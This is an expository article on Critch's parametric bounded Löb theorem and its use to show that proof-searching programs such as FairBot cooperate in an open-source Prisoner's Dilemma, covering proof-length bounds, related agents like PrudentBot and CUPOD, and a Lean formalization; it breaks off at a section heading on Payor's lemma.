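# Critch's Parametric Bounded Löb Theorem and Cooperation Between Programs That Read Each Other's Code

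## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, and the problem Critch set out to solve

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns what a formal system of mathematics can prove about its own proofs. In 2016 Andrew Critch, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a version of it for reasoners that can look only for proofs up to a fixed length. He wanted to use it in game theory to study whether two programs that read each other's source code can cooperate in a game that normally gives each side a reason to betray the other.

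In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

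People have long looked for a sound argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces one attempt to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, because they will reach the same conclusion. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The argument is contentious because it relies on a similarity between the players that neither can inspect. Players that are programs can check for that similarity by reading each other's code.

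### Programs in place of players

In an open-source game, each designer submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and returns C or D. The designers receive the payoffs. A designer can therefore make cooperation conditional on what the other side has written. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither designer would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of DefectBot, the program that always returns D, form a program equilibrium, and so do some pairs of programs that cooperate.

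The simplest cooperative example is IsMeBot (Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot). It compares the opponent's code with its own, returns C if the two texts are identical, and otherwise returns D. Such a program can be written because there are standard ways to give a program access to its own text. Two copies of IsMeBot cooperate and earn 2 each. If one designer switches to any other program, the remaining IsMeBot returns D and that designer earns at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Economists knew of this construction in the 1980s, well before Tennenholtz's paper.

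IsMeBot can fail to cooperate when two people write it separately. If one of them adds a comment such as "version 2", which the computer ignores when it runs the code, the programs still do the same thing, but their texts differ, so both return D and each designer gets 1. Giving IsMeBot a list of approved texts would require someone to decide in advance which ones belong on it. Naively running the opponent's program to see what it does also fails if the opponent does the same, because each simulation starts another and neither program ever returns a move.

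### FairBot

A more flexible program looks for a proof about the opponent's behaviour. Fix a proof system S, such as Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in S is a string of characters that a computer can check line by line. Fix also a number k. Then FairBot_k is this program:

```
FairBot_k(opponent):
    for each string of at most k characters:
        if the string is a proof in S that
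           opponent(FairBot_k) = C:
            return C
    return D
```

There are finitely many strings of at most k characters, so FairBot_k always halts, though the search may take absurdly long.

CooperateBot returns C whatever its input. A proof that it cooperates with FairBot_k only has to quote CooperateBot's code and note that its only instruction is to return C. If the shortest such proof takes about 500 characters, the search fails with k = 100, so FairBot_k defects and gets 3 points while CooperateBot gets 0. With k = 10,000 the search succeeds and both get 2, so FairBot_k oddly scores one point less with the longer search. The proof has to mention FairBot_k, whose code contains the number k, but writing k takes only one more binary digit each time k doubles. A large enough k therefore always leaves room for the proof.

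If S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then there is no proof of any length that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot_k therefore defects against DefectBot for every k, and both get 1. Against any opponent, FairBot_k returns C only if it finds a proof that the opponent returns C, and a sound S proves this only if it is true. FairBot_k is therefore *unexploitable* when S is sound, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

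The question is whether FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself. If it does, two copies form a program equilibrium, because no designer can get the payoff of 3 from an opponent that can't be exploited. If it defects, FairBot_k is a cautious program that cooperates with simple programs but not with its own copies.

There is a good argument that the program defects against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other cooperates. The other cooperates only if its own search succeeds, so the proof must establish that there is a proof of at most k characters that the first copy cooperates. That depends on a further proof, and so on without end. The length limit seems to rule out any way around this regress. The plain way to prove what a program does is to write out its run step by step, but this run checks the strings of up to k characters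 one after another, and no useful record of it fits into k characters. The proof could instead skip the run and display the string that the other copy will find. By symmetry, that string is a proof of the same kind, so the shortest such proof would have to contain another at least as long as itself, plus some explanation, which is impossible. By this argument, both searches fail and both programs return D.

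Readers raised a version of this objection as soon as Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) described such programs on the forum LessWrong in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). One predicted that such a program would use up its enormous allowance of steps trying to compute its own output, and then return the default. Critch gave another reason for doubt, unrelated to length, in his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the code, so it is hard to see how anyone could prove that the outcome must be C.

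### Löb's theorem

Logicians had the tool to answer this question decades earlier for a FairBot with no limit on proof length. The tool relies on arithmetic's ability to express statements about proofs. Each symbol of S is given a code number, and these codes are combined so that each formula and each proof also has its own number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so S can express "the number x codes a correct proof of the formula with number y" as a statement about numbers. The notation □p stands for "some number codes a proof of p in S", and □_k p stands for the same statement with the proof limited to k characters.

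Löb's theorem, for any S that includes Peano Arithmetic, is then:

> If S proves □p → p, then S proves p.

The theorem shows that S can prove "if p has a proof, then p" only when it can prove p itself. This is surprising because the conditional only expresses trust in S about p, and it seems that it should hold for every p. If p is "0 = 1", proving the conditional would let S prove 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem. A consistent S cannot prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove the conditional either. Since S does prove that 0 and 1 differ, this conditional is equivalent to "0 = 1 has no proof", which says that S is consistent. A consistent S therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

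### Cooperation without a limit on proofs

Barasz and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, drop the bound k on proof length. Their FairBot cooperates exactly when Peano Arithmetic has a proof, of any length, that the opponent cooperates with it. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □p mean that Peano Arithmetic proves p. Peano Arithmetic can prove □p → p from the definition of FairBot. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves p, so the two FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

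The proof also works when the two programs are different. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". By the definitions of the two programs, □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" can be turned into a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) implies both B and A. By Löb's theorem, A and B are therefore both true. The programs can have different comments and be written in different languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, including some that contradict each other, provided that the systems share a suitable common core.

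FairBot's code treats the two consistent outcomes differently. To prove that FairBot defects against itself, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove that the search for a proof of cooperation fails. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one search fails would mean proving Peano Arithmetic's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. This obstacle does not apply to a proof of cooperation.

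FairBot does leave money on the table with CooperateBot, as the case of large k already showed. Barasz and colleagues count this as a real defect. Plenty of things in the world behave like CooperateBot without being anyone to cooperate with; their example is a cold virus that "declines" to mutate into something worse, to which nobody feels obliged to return the favour. Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates if two things hold:

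- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the test against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets the payoff of 3. FairBot passes, but only because the test uses the stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot when its proof search fails, and Peano Arithmetic alone cannot prove that a search fails. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot and with itself, by the same Löb argument as before. Like FairBot, it cannot be exploited.

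The check on how the opponent plays against DefectBot is necessary within the class of programs that Barasz and colleagues study, called *modal agents*. A modal agent chooses its move solely by whether proofs exist of certain statements about how the opponent plays against it and against simpler agents. If it checks only how the opponent plays against it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because once Peano Arithmetic has proved that FairBot will cooperate, the agent cannot tell the two apart. There is also a mechanical way to compute which modal agents cooperate with each other without searching through proofs, and two of the researchers wrote a program that does it.

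But none of these agents can play a game, because no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether Peano Arithmetic proves it. A FairBot that kept searching for a proof would never return D, because however long it searched, a longer proof might still exist. Critch's main complaint about the paper was that its "agents" were mathematical functions that no computer could calculate.

### What was missing before 2016

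Barasz and colleagues knew this and regarded it as a technicality. They worked without length limits because proofs with explicit bounds are untidy. They wrote that bounded variants of Löb's theorem were "well-known among logicians", and that with the right parameters all their theorems would therefore hold for real algorithms. They did not work this out, but Critch did so for FairBot in a proof he posted in 2016 and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. PrudentBot is harder because it must establish that a search fails, which causes separate problems once proofs have a length limit.

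The bounded question predates the unbounded paper. In a post announcing that paper, also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire credits FairBot to a 2010 post by Slepnev. The programs in Slepnev's post check all proofs up to a very large fixed size (strictly, they look for a proof that both return the same move). Slepnev offered only a tentative argument that they cooperate, and a commenter asked whether the intermediate proofs stayed under the limit or whether raising the limit would lengthen them too. Slepnev's 2012 draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, states a bounded Löb theorem and derives cooperation from it, but leaves the space for the theorem's proof empty. In the discussion, he called finding a correct formulation "surprisingly tricky".

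Critch doubted that the gap was a formality. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he recalls that several people expected bounded agents to cooperate, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He notes that sometimes a proof hasn't been written because the claim is false. Some properties hold only for infinite objects. For example, an infinite set can be matched one to one with a proper subset of itself. Cooperation by way of Löb's theorem might similarly have been possible only for unbounded agents.

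The classical theorem does not apply as it stands. It requires □p → p, the claim that a proof of *any* length would make p true. FairBot_k supports only □_k p → p, because a proof of at most k characters would make it cooperate, but it would not find a longer one. The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied how long a system's proofs about its own bounded consistency must be, and Critch thought he could almost have just cited that work. But statements about these agents often refer to the same length limit that applies to their proofs. The code of FairBot_k contains k, so "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" is a different statement for each k, and raising the limit to make room for a proof also changes the statement to be proved. Critch therefore needed a theorem about a family of statements p(k), where the limit on proof length depends on the same k.

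## The bounded Löb theorem and its proof, step by step

The parametric bounded Löb theorem (Critch, 2016) concerns a formula p(k) with one free variable k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", and a computable function f that sets the limit on proof length for each k.

> Suppose S proves, for all k above some number k₁, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). If f grows fast enough, then there is a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

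The hypothesis is that a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters would make p(k) true. FairBot_k meets it with f(k) = k.

The word "parametric" refers to the k inside p(k). S proves the single statement "for all k > k̂, p(k)", with a proof of some fixed length N, rather than proving p(1001), p(1002) and so on separately. To prove one case, we add a line that substitutes a particular k for the variable. With k written in binary, this adds about lg k characters (lg is the logarithm to base 2) for each occurrence of k in the formula. For k = 2^100, which is about 10^30, the total is N plus a few hundred characters. The limit on proof length grows like k, while the added length grows only like lg k, so the proof fits once k is large enough. If each k needed its own argument, the proof for the limit k could be longer than k.

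Soon after the preprint appeared, Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that k̂ might be a "non-standard" number. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of larger structures with extra elements that exceed every ordinary number, and no first-order axioms can exclude those structures. If k̂ were one of the extra elements, the theorem would not apply to any program a person could run. The objection fails because the theorem provides an ordinary number k̂, which one could write out in digits, and a finite proof in S of "for all k > k̂, p(k)" with those digits in it, not just a proof in S that some k̂ exists. That proof covers every ordinary k above k̂.

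### The rules and what they cost

Critch measures a proof's length in characters rather than lines, because a line can be any length and a search through all proofs of at most k lines might never end. He also requires S to write numbers in binary or an equally compact notation. Textbook arithmetic often writes k as a zero preceded by k successor signs, and in that notation stating p(k) would take more than k characters. S must also allow abbreviations, so that a proof can introduce a short name for a long expression and reuse it.

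Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* presents the classical proof using three rules about provability. Critch attaches a proof length to each rule and adds another rule for the parameter.

| Rule | Without lengths | With lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | If S proves p, then S proves □p | If S proves p in n characters, then S proves □_n p |
| Implication distribution | □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | □_a(p → q) → (□_b p → □_c q), with c about a + b |
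| Quantifier distribution | Not needed | □_n(for all k, p(k)) → for all k, □_m p(k), with m about n plus a multiple of lg k |
| Inner necessitation | □p → □□p | □_n p → □_E(n) □_n p |

Implication distribution joins a proof of p → q to a proof of p and adds q as the last line. Quantifier distribution substitutes a particular k, as described above.

Inner necessitation is the rule that adds most to proof length. If p has a proof of n characters, then S can confirm this with a second proof that describes the first and checks it line by line. The second proof is usually longer, and its length is at most E(n), where E is what Critch calls the *proof expansion function*. Ordinary necessitation starts from a known proof, whereas inner necessitation requires S to prove a general statement about every possible proof of up to n characters.

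The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma, which produces formulas that refer to themselves. Take any formula G(n, k) about two numbers. The parametric version of the lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) for which S proves

> for all k, ψ(k) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, k),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. The construction resembles a program that prints its own text. Let s(n) be the code number of the formula that results from taking formula number n and putting the number n itself in place of its first variable. This is a mechanical operation on text, so S can express it. Now let a be the code number of the formula G(s(n), k), and let ψ(k) be the formula G(s(a), k). Since ψ is what results from putting a into formula number a, its code number is s(a). S can verify this, so it can prove that ψ(k) is equivalent to G(⌜ψ⌝, k).

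### The proof

The proof uses two auxiliary limits, g(k) and h(k), that lie between lg k and f(k). If f(k) = k, we can choose g(k) = (lg k)² and h(k) = √k. Below, ψ, p, f, g and h depend on k, and "about" means up to constant factors and terms.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ such that S proves ψ ↔ (□_g ψ → p) for all k. In words, ψ is the sentence "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

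2. One half of this equivalence is ψ → (□_g ψ → p). S proves it for all k at once by a proof of fixed length, so for each k it has a proof of about lg k characters. Suppose that ψ has a proof of g characters. Joining the two yields a proof of □_g ψ → p in about g + lg k characters. Suppose also that □_g ψ has a proof of h characters. Joining again yields a proof of p in about g + h + lg k characters. If f is at least this large, then S proves □_g ψ → (□_h □_g ψ → □_f p).

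3. By inner necessitation, □_g ψ → □_E(g) □_g ψ. If E(g) is at most h, the middle condition in the last formula follows from the first one and can go. What remains is □_g ψ → □_f p. The hypothesis of the theorem, □_f p → p, now comes in for the first time and turns this into □_g ψ → p.

4. But "□_g ψ → p" is equivalent to ψ. S has therefore proved ψ(k) for all large k, without any assumption left over, and this proof has a fixed length. For each particular k, ψ(k) then has a proof of that length plus a multiple of lg k. Once g(k) exceeds this total, the proof fits within g(k) characters, and S can prove that it does. So S proves □_g ψ.

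5. S now has both □_g ψ → p and □_g ψ, and it concludes p(k) for every k above some threshold.

A later post, *Löb's Lemma*, recommends separating the parts of the classical argument that use □p → p from the parts that do not. The bounded proof first uses the corresponding assumption partway through step 3, after deriving □_g ψ → □_f p. Everything up to and including that implication holds for any formula p, even a false one.

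The proof is also not subject to the earlier argument that the shortest proof of cooperation would have to contain another proof at least as long as itself. Step 4 relies on a finished proof of ψ, which is a different statement from p, and the proof of p mentioned in step 2 never has to be written out.

### The limits in numbers

The proof depends on three inequalities. If we ignore all constants, then for k = 2^100 and linear E, lg k is 100, g is 10,000, h is 2^50 (about 10^15), and f is about 10^30.

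| Where | What must hold | At k = 2^100 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | g + h + lg k ≤ f | 10,000 + 10^15 + 100 ≤ 10^30 |
| Step 3 | E(g) ≤ h | 10,000 ≤ 10^15 |
| Step 4 | lg k ≤ g | 100 ≤ 10,000 |

The first two have enormous slack. Step 3 would still work even if S needed a billion characters to verify each character of a proof. The constants would cause trouble in Step 4, because g must also have room for the fixed-length proof of ψ, and 10,000 characters is probably far too few for a fully formal argument of this kind. A larger k or a larger g would fix this. If E is linear, for example, one could take g = √k and h = k/2.

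These inequalities also determine how fast f must grow. Step 4 requires g to outgrow every multiple of lg k, and steps 2 and 3 require f to be large enough to accommodate E(g). So in general f must eventually exceed E(c·lg k) for every constant c. If E is linear, f only has to outgrow every multiple of lg k, which f(k) = k does easily.

The theorem needs some growth condition of this kind. Suppose f(k) were half of lg k, and let p(k) be the false statement "k ≠ k". A proof ends with the statement it proves, and writing the number k takes about lg k digits, so no proof of p(k) fits within f(k) characters. S can prove that none fits, so it can prove the implication □_f p → p, because the first half is false. Without the growth condition, the theorem would then imply that S proves "k ≠ k". Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, restate the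 theorem for linear E but require only that f exceed *some* positive multiple of lg k, which allows this counterexample. The error doesn't affect their results, since they always use f(k) = k or f(k) = k/2.

S itself must also prove the inequalities, because steps 2 to 4 take place inside S, for all large k at once, and one computable function can outgrow another without S being able to prove it. This seems to be what went wrong in the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019). The mathematician Lionel Levine had asked OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol to audit a list of open problems, and the model found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) reports that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026, and refers to the "internal domination" that the theorem requires. This most naturally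 means that S must prove that f dominates the other terms. For f(k) = k and an E with a simple explicit bound, the inequalities are elementary facts about logarithms and powers, so the correction does not affect the case that FairBot_k needs.

### How long is a proof that a proof is correct?

The growth of E matters more. If E(n) were 2^n, then E(c·lg k) would be k^c, which is already k² for c = 2. The function f(k) = k does not grow faster than k², so the theorem would not apply to FairBot_k.

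Critch's general theorem does not specify E, but he argued that it should be linear for realistic provers. Critch and colleagues assume there is a constant e* such that any proof of n characters has a verification in S of at most e*·n characters. They assume this because a computer can check proofs in realistic formal systems in linear time.

This is plausible, but the running time of a checker and the length of a proof about that checker are different quantities. A proof in S has to describe the string as a number, describe each stage of the check as a relation between numbers, and show that each stage follows from the one before. In a bare system of arithmetic, each of these can make the proof much longer, so someone had to work out how long the proof is in an actual system.

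*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) proves the theorem for f(k) = k in Lean 4, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. Its formal system S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for the moves C and D, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1. A proof is a tree with a set of formulas at each node, and its length is essentially the number of symbols in the whole tree. Writing in September, Levine could report a Lean proof only for a version "in a bespoke proof calculus".

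Duclaux and colleagues have a polynomial of degree 16 in place of linear E. If a statement has a proof of length n, then S can verify this with a proof of length at most polynomial in n, with that degree, and S proves that this holds for every k. Sixteen is an upper bound, so a linear bound might also hold for their system. Part of the exponent may come from how they write proofs, since they do not use abbreviations and a formula that stays in use counts again at every node.

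An exponent of 16 is tolerable because the proof applies E only to g(k), which can be a small power of lg k, and never to anything near k characters long. In the most favourable case, g(k) is about lg k, and the comparison is between (lg k)^16 and k. At k = 2^100 the power is 10^32 and k is only about 10^30, so the verification would not fit. From about k = 2^109 onwards, (lg k)^16 stays below k, and at k = 2^200 it is roughly 10^37 against 10^60. With g(k) = (lg k)², as in the worked example, the exponent doubles to 32 and the crossing point moves to k = 2^256. The theorem needs only that k eventually exceeds any given polynomial in lg k.

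None of these numbers is the theorem's threshold k̂. They leave out the constants in the polynomial and the length of the fixed proof of ψ, either of which could affect k̂ more than the crossing point does. Nobody has computed k̂ for any system. Levine lists this as an open problem, along with the question of how much longer the conclusion's proof can be than the hypothesis's proof in the classical Löb theorem. He writes that an explicit polynomial bound on this increase would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first computation, he suggests running the search for two particular programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

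The formalization has about 159,000 lines of Lean and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Lean checks the agents' work, so a reader does not have to trust them, but a person still has to check that the definitions mean what they should. Everything else rests on ten of these definitions and an existing library for mathematical logic.

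The first 23,000 lines define the system and prove the diagonal lemma and the bounded Löb theorem, assuming bounded inner necessitation. Proving that assumption took another 96,000 lines, about 60 percent of the project. In place of this proof, Critch and colleagues had made a single assumption in an appendix. It was stronger than anything anyone has proved about this system, but the part the theorem depends on was correct.

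### A more direct proof

Even people who accept every step may find the proof unsatisfying, since ψ has no obvious connection to anything two cooperating parties would think about. Critch and colleagues concede this, and the first open problem in their 2022 paper asks for a proof of Löb's theorem that does without ψ. They conjecture that one could construct an entire proof that refers to itself, on this pattern:

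1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. Therefore □C.
3. By assumption, □C → C.
4. Therefore C.

Here C is any statement, not the move in the game. The difficulty is in line 1. A proof cannot contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would be as long as the whole proof. It could refer to itself by a description, much as ψ does, but S would then have to prove that the described string is a valid proof. Since line 1 is part of that string, it needs a justification that does not already assume line 1 is valid.

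Critch and colleagues wanted such a proof partly for use outside mathematics. Two institutions that had inspected each other's rules could sign a short document whose argument followed the four lines, and their staff could understand it without learning any logic. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* instead changes what the programs try to prove, so that they can cooperate without the theorem. The Lean formalization uses the diagonal lemma, as Critch's proof does.

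## How the theorem makes programs cooperate

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", and let f(k) = k. The bounded Löb theorem applies if S can prove that a proof of p(k) within k characters would make p(k) true. The reasoning follows the program's code:

1. Suppose some string of at most k characters is a proof of p(k).
2. FairBot_k goes through every string of at most k characters until one passes its test, so it reaches this string unless an earlier one passes first.
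3. A string passes if it proves "opponent(FairBot_k) = C". Here the opponent is FairBot_k, so that sentence is p(k), and this string passes.
4. Once a string has passed, the next instruction is to return C. So FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k.

None of this depends on the value of k, so S can prove it for all k at once without running any search. The growth condition also holds, so the theorem gives a k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k above k̂. If S is sound, p(k) is true for all these k, so both copies return C and each designer gets 2.

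The regress argument leads to the opposite conclusion because it leaves out the possibility of proving that the other copy's search succeeds without writing out the search or the string it finds. The proof contains a short proof of the auxiliary sentence ψ and a general argument that any short proof of ψ can be extended to a proof of p(k). Together these show that p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, which is the only assumption in step 1.

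Critch put this question to dozens of people before publishing, and all of them got it wrong at first. Critch and colleagues later asked it in several talks, to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% expected the proof search to fail and the program to return D. This evidence is anecdotal, and the guesses in the talks were not independent because people had discussed the question first.

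### Why neither designer would switch

FairBot_k is unexploitable as long as S is sound. Duclaux and colleagues prove that their version of S is sound rather than assuming it. All of S's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers if C stands for 0 and D for 1, and the rules of logic lead from true statements only to true ones.

When k is large, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate, so each designer gets 2. Neither designer could get 3 by submitting a different program against the other's copy, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

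Mutual defection between two DefectBots is also an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues show that for every equilibrium in plain moves, programs that always play those moves are in equilibrium too. The theorem therefore gives designers a safe way to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Still, a designer who expects to face DefectBot can submit FairBot_k instead of DefectBot and still earn 1. The other designer can then raise both payoffs to 2 by submitting FairBot_k too.

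### Different programs with different limits

Two copies of one program could also have cooperated by comparing their texts, as IsMeBot does. The advantage of proofs is that they can work between programs that look nothing alike. For this, Critch defines a property called *G-fairness*, where G is an increasing function. A program A_k with a limit k is G-fair if S proves the following about every opponent:

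> If "the opponent cooperates with A_k" has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, then A_k cooperates with the opponent.

The allowance G(ℓ) is needed because a proof about a program has to mention that program. Suppose A's limit is one million characters, and the opponent's own limit is a number with ten million binary digits. Without an allowance, even the sentence to be proved is too long for A. FairBot_k becomes G-fair if its search limit is raised from k to k + G(ℓ). The definition does not restrict what a program does when no short proof exists, so even CooperateBot is G-fair. A designer who also wants to be safe from exploitation needs a program like FairBot_k, which defects when no short proof exists.

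The *robust cooperation theorem* then concerns any two G-fair programs A and B. There is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all limits m and n above r. In slightly simplified form, the theorem requires that:

- f is an increasing function that a program can compute.
- f(k) eventually exceeds E(c·lg k) for every constant c, as in the bounded Löb theorem.
- G(ℓ) exceeds f(2^ℓ), with some room to spare.

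If E is linear, f(k) = (lg k)² grows fast enough. Then f(2^ℓ) = ℓ², and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is more than large enough. For an opponent whose code has 1,000 characters, the allowance is 7 million characters on top of k. That figure depends heavily on E. With the degree-16 polynomial from the Lean formalization, one could take f(k) = (lg k)^17, but the same opponent would need an allowance of more than 10^51 characters.

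The bounded Löb theorem is about statements with a single k, but the two programs have separate limits, so Critch uses a statement of *eventual cooperation*. Let p(k) be "for all m and n above k, A_m and B_n cooperate with each other", and suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Substituting any m and n above k into that proof gives a proof that B_n cooperates with A_m, and adds some multiple of lg m + lg n characters.

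A_m's limit on proof length is m + G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of B_n's code. The m term easily covers the multiple of lg m in the proof's length. B_n's code contains n in binary, so ℓ is at least lg n, and n is at most 2^ℓ. Since k is below n, f(k) is at most f(2^ℓ), and G(ℓ) exceeds f(2^ℓ) by enough to cover the multiple of lg n as well. The proof is therefore short enough for A_m, which cooperates because it is G-fair. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that B_n cooperates. So a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters would make p(k) true, and by the bounded Löb theorem S proves p(k) for all large k. Any of these k can serve as r.

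As in the unbounded case, the two programs can differ in language, comments, and the order in which they try candidate proofs. Their limits can also differ, for example 10^40 and 10^4000. But they must share a proof system, and both limits must exceed r, which depends on both programs. An author who doesn't know the opponent's code can't calculate r in advance.

FairBot_k can defect against a program that does cooperate, if the proof of that cooperation is too long. Suppose an opponent runs a scrambling calculation for 10^30 steps and returns C if the last digit is even. If it is, the only obvious proof that the opponent cooperates is a record of all the steps, so FairBot_k will defect unless k is enormous. Critch and colleagues regard this as a merit, because FairBot_k rewards cooperation that others can verify and gives the author of "spaghetti code" a reason to tidy it up.

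The result also extends to programs that act at random. The example program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these figures are 0.8 and 0.81. One copy will sometimes cooperate while the other defects, which happens to each copy 9% of the time in the independent case.

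### The objection from causal decision theory

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Two programs that run separately do not affect each other's output. The objection is that once FairBot_k has found its proof, the other program's C is settled, so FairBot_k would earn 3 instead of 2 by printing D.

Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot_k while FairBot_k cooperates. Suppose a designer submits TrickBot, a copy of FairBot_k changed to return D after a successful search. TrickBot returns D whether or not its search succeeds, so it always defects, like DefectBot. FairBot_k cannot find a proof that TrickBot cooperates, so it defects too. The designer gets 1, but would have gotten 2 by submitting FairBot_k unchanged.

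D does earn more than C against a fixed C, as the objection says. The objection would also matter in practice if a designer could show one program and run another, but the theorem assumes that the code each side reads is the code that runs. Under that assumption, a deterministic program can't depart from its code at the last moment. The designer can choose which program to submit, and this choice causally affects the opponent's move because the opponent reads the code. So a designer who follows causal decision theory and expects to face FairBot_k has good reason to submit FairBot_k. This reply doesn't help an agent who can't commit to code beforehand, or whose opponent can't read it.

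### Defection by the same argument

The bounded Löb theorem does not itself favour cooperation. Critch and colleagues call FairBot_k "DUPOC", for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also study its mirror image, CUPOD_k, or "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD_k searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

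When S is sound, CUPOD_k never exploits anyone, because it defects only against an opponent that it has proved will defect. But it can be exploited. With k = 10, it cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. A limit of a billion characters is more than enough for such a proof.

Now let p(k) be "CUPOD_k defects against CUPOD_k". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CUPOD_k finds it and defects, so p(k) is true. The bounded Löb theorem applies as before, so for large k the two copies defect and get 1 each. The regress argument, which would have led us to expect cooperation here, fails again.

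Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they open their books to each other, each may be able to predict that the other will defect, and then both will defect. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that such institutions adopt a rule like FairBot's *before* becoming transparent. The theorem applies here only by analogy, since no organisation searches through formal proofs, but the analogy does suggest checking what each side does when it can't predict the other.

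### Programs that test a conditional

FairBot_k looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. It might be more natural to test whether the opponent cooperates if the program itself does. CIMCIC_k, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", searches for a proof of that conditional that is at most k characters long. It is unexploitable by nearly the same argument that applies to FairBot_k. If CIMCIC_k cooperates, it has proved the conditional, so the conditional is true, and since CIMCIC_k cooperates, the opponent does too.

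Suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 characters that two copies of CIMCIC_k both cooperate. A few more characters turn it into a proof of the conditional each copy looks for, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. For large k, the longer proof still fits within k characters, so both copies find such a proof and cooperate. The bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k/2 then shows that they cooperate even without assuming that the shorter proof exists. The same argument works for CIMCIC_k against FairBot_k.

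A conditional in logic is also true whenever its first half is false, and Critch and colleagues made a mistake over this with another program, DIMCID_k. The name stands for "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent", and the program is meant to pre-empt exploitation. As an easy exercise, they asked what it does against CooperateBot. It defects, but they answered that both cooperate, which seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

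Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID_k defects when k is large. Let p be "DIMCID_k defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID_k tries to prove "if I cooperate, then the opponent defects", which is equivalent to "p or q", and defects if it finds a proof. Adding a few characters to a proof of p gives a proof of "p or q". So a short enough proof of p would make p true, and by the bounded Löb theorem p has a proof for all large k. The argument doesn't depend on q, so DIMCID_k defects against any given opponent once k is large enough, and it scores 3 points against CooperateBot. The result also answers a question Critch and colleagues had left open about what happens when DIMCID_k plays FairBot_k. DIMCID_k defects, so FairBot_k can't prove that DIMCID_k cooperates, and both defect.

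CIMCIC_k avoids the mirror-image problem. A short proof that CIMCIC_k defects would also prove its conditional, so CIMCIC_k would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. If S is sound, no such proof exists. By contrast, a proof that DIMCID_k defects leads it to defect, which makes the proof's conclusion true.

### Payor's lemma

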